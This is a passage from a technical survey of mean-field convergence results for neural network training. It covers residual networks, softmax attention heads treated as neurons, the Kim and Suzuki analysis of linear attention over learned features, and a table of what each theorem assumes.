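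Like mixture convexity, this form of convexity does not describe how gradient descent moves. *Modeling from Features* also obtains a convex problem, by representing each neuron as its outputs on the N training inputs, a vector of N numbers whatever the network's width. A suitable penalty, such as a relative entropy, might then allow training to find the optimum, but Fang and colleagues leave open how a deep network evolves under such a penalty.

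### Residual networks

In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input. Fang and colleagues prove that, under conditions that include a convex loss, if the training flow for this architecture converges, it ends at a global minimum. Nguyen and Pham explain that a skip connection links the first layer directly to the second-to-last one, so the variety of features in the first layer reaches the end of the network even if the layers in between don't preserve it.

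With many layers that each make a small change, the input moves along a differential equation,

dx/ds = ∫ φ(θ; x) dμ_s(θ)

where s runs from 0 to 1 through the depth of the network and each depth has its own distribution μ_s. Even linear neurons then give a non-convex problem. If φ(θ; x) = θx, the output is e^q·x, where q is the average of θ over all neurons and depths. For one input, 1, with label 1, the loss is ½(e^q − 1)², which curves downwards in q where e^q is below ½.

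The same example shows how a small initial loss can help. The squared slope is 2e^{2q} times the loss, so training is slow when q is very negative. But the loss never rises, so if it starts at L₀ < ½, e^q stays at or above 1 − √(2L₀). For L₀ = 0.08 this bound is 0.6, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^{−0.72t}. In general, if a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant κ holds within some distance of the start, the flow travels no further than √(2L₀/κ), so a small enough L₀ keeps it in the region where the condition holds.

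A result of this type exists for transformers, the architecture of large language models. Transformers alternate attention layers with ordinary layers of neurons and have residual connections. Petit and colleagues report that Barboni and colleagues proved convergence when the initial loss is small, in the limit where both the depth and the number of attention heads go to infinity. For residual networks without attention, Lu and colleagues gave conditions under which stationary points are global optima, but Pham and Nguyen point out that these conditions require strong assumptions on the support of the limit.

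### Attention heads as neurons

An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors x_1, …, x_n, called tokens. Each head computes a weighted average of the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. Petit and colleagues study one layer that makes a prediction from the last token:

f(X) = (1/m) Σ_i V_i ψ(A_i; X),  ψ(A; X) = Σ_j p_j x_j

where p_j is proportional to exp(x_j·Ax_n). This normalisation of exponentials is called softmax. A is a score matrix, which determines how much attention the last token pays to each of the others, and V is a value matrix, which turns the average into an output. The prediction is an average over heads and linear in each V_i. A head is therefore like a neuron with output weights V and other parameters A, and the lifted risk is convex.

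The theory of escape regions then applies under the same conditions as for GELU networks. The initial distribution must have full support and light enough tails, the distribution must converge in W₂ during training, and |g|², now as a function of A, must have a non-degenerate maximum for every non-optimal distribution. The loss may be the squared loss or the cross-entropy. The tokens need a finite moment of order 14, and the context length n is fixed. There is no condition on the size of the initial loss.

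The main difference from a standard transformer is that Petit and colleagues train A directly, whereas in practice each head has a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, with A = KᵀQ. They do this because training Q and K adds another non-convex factorisation and violates their assumptions on the gradients. Training A directly also allows matrices that KᵀQ cannot represent. For example, with tokens of dimension 512 and keys of dimension 64, KᵀQ has rank at most 64, but A may have rank 512.

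Their construction for bounded activations needs a single output weight, so it applies only when tokens and outputs are single numbers. Extending it would probably also require the slopes to be well behaved at large A. As A grows, softmax approaches a rule that attends only to the highest-scoring token. Petit and colleagues prove that the outputs converge uniformly to those of this rule, but they also construct a two-token case in which the rescaled slope grows like log r for a score matrix of size r.

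Huan and Yuan, whose work Petit and colleagues cite as the closest to their own, study heads in a simplified version of the attention used for text prediction. Under additional assumptions, they prove convergence to sets of stationary points, but their result leaves open whether these points are optimal.

### Attention on top of learned features

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, analyse a model in which attention does make the lifted problem non-convex. The model sees examples (x_i, y_i) of a task and has to predict y for a new input x. All tasks have the form y = v·f*(x), with the same k features f* but different coefficients v. A two-layer network h_μ with k outputs processes the inputs, and an attention layer without softmax combines them:

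ŷ = (1/n) Σ_i y_i h_μ(x_i)ᵀ W h_μ(x)

Here W is a trainable k × k matrix. Because h_μ appears twice, the prediction is quadratic in μ. Let k = 1, W = 1 and h_μ = c·f*, where the feature f* and the coefficient v each have mean square 1. With a very long list of examples, the prediction is c²·v·f*(x) and the loss is ½(1 − c²)². Both c = 1 and c = −1 give zero loss, but an equal mixture of the two distributions has c = 0 and a loss of ½.

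Kim and Suzuki assume that W trains so much faster than the neurons that it is always optimal for the current μ. The remaining objective is the error of the best linear prediction of f* from h_μ. It has many minimisers, because h_μ can be any invertible linear transformation of f*.

The main theorem of *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context* replaces convexity with a weaker property. If μ is not optimal and the k outputs of h_μ are linearly independent, the loss has a slope of at most 0 along some mixture path from μ towards a transformed copy of an optimal distribution. If the slope is 0 along all such paths, the loss curves downwards along at least one of them. The remaining problem therefore has saddle points but no spurious local minima. The loss is at least r/2 at every saddle, where r is a lower bound on the mean square of the features in any direction.

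These are mixture paths, which gradient descent cannot follow. Kim and Suzuki therefore change the training. Whenever neurons become too scarce somewhere relative to a fixed reference distribution, their method deletes a random share γ of all neurons and replaces them with draws from that distribution. Neurons are then always available where the first variation is low, and a slope of −δ along a mixture path guarantees that the loss falls at a rate at least proportional to γδ². Once the loss is below 0.49r, it falls to any ε in time of order k²/(γε), regardless of the input dimension.

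They also argue that the unmodified flow avoids saddles from almost every starting point, but concede that the argument is only formal, partly because the space of distributions has no natural measure to define "almost every". Leaving a saddle can also take a very long time, which is why Yamamoto and colleagues designed their perturbed flow for such problems.

The theory assumes smooth, bounded activations, output weights of length at most 1, and a known number of features. In an experiment with 500 sigmoid neurons, 20 input dimensions and 5 features, ordinary training of μ and W together reached the global optimum in much the same way as the model with W already optimised. The analysis also covers a three-layer network whose last layer is linear and trains much faster than the rest.

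### Architectures with and without a theorem

| Architecture | Result in the mean-field limit | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, fully connected | Global minimum if the weights converge | Bounded activations |
| Any depth, fully connected | Global minimum if the weights converge | Correlated initial weights |
| Residual network | Global minimum if the flow converges | Convex loss and further conditions |
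| One softmax attention layer | Global minimum if the flow converges | Score matrix trained directly, non-degeneracy |
| Two-layer network with linear attention | No spurious local minima | Attention trains much faster |
| Infinitely deep and wide transformer | Convergence | Small initial loss |

Petit and colleagues also cite a result by Agazzi and colleagues for Elman networks, a simple type of network that processes sequences step by step. The loss of these networks goes to 0 if the weights converge and the initialisation meets certain conditions.

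None of these theorems covers a standard transformer of finite depth, with softmax attention, separate query and key matrices, normalisation and layers of neurons. Even a single attention layer has no such guarantee when it is trained through separate query and key matrices. Petit and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with training by Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers. The theorems of Pham and Nguyen do not cover fully connected ReLU networks with several hidden layers, or networks of four or more layers with independent initial weights.
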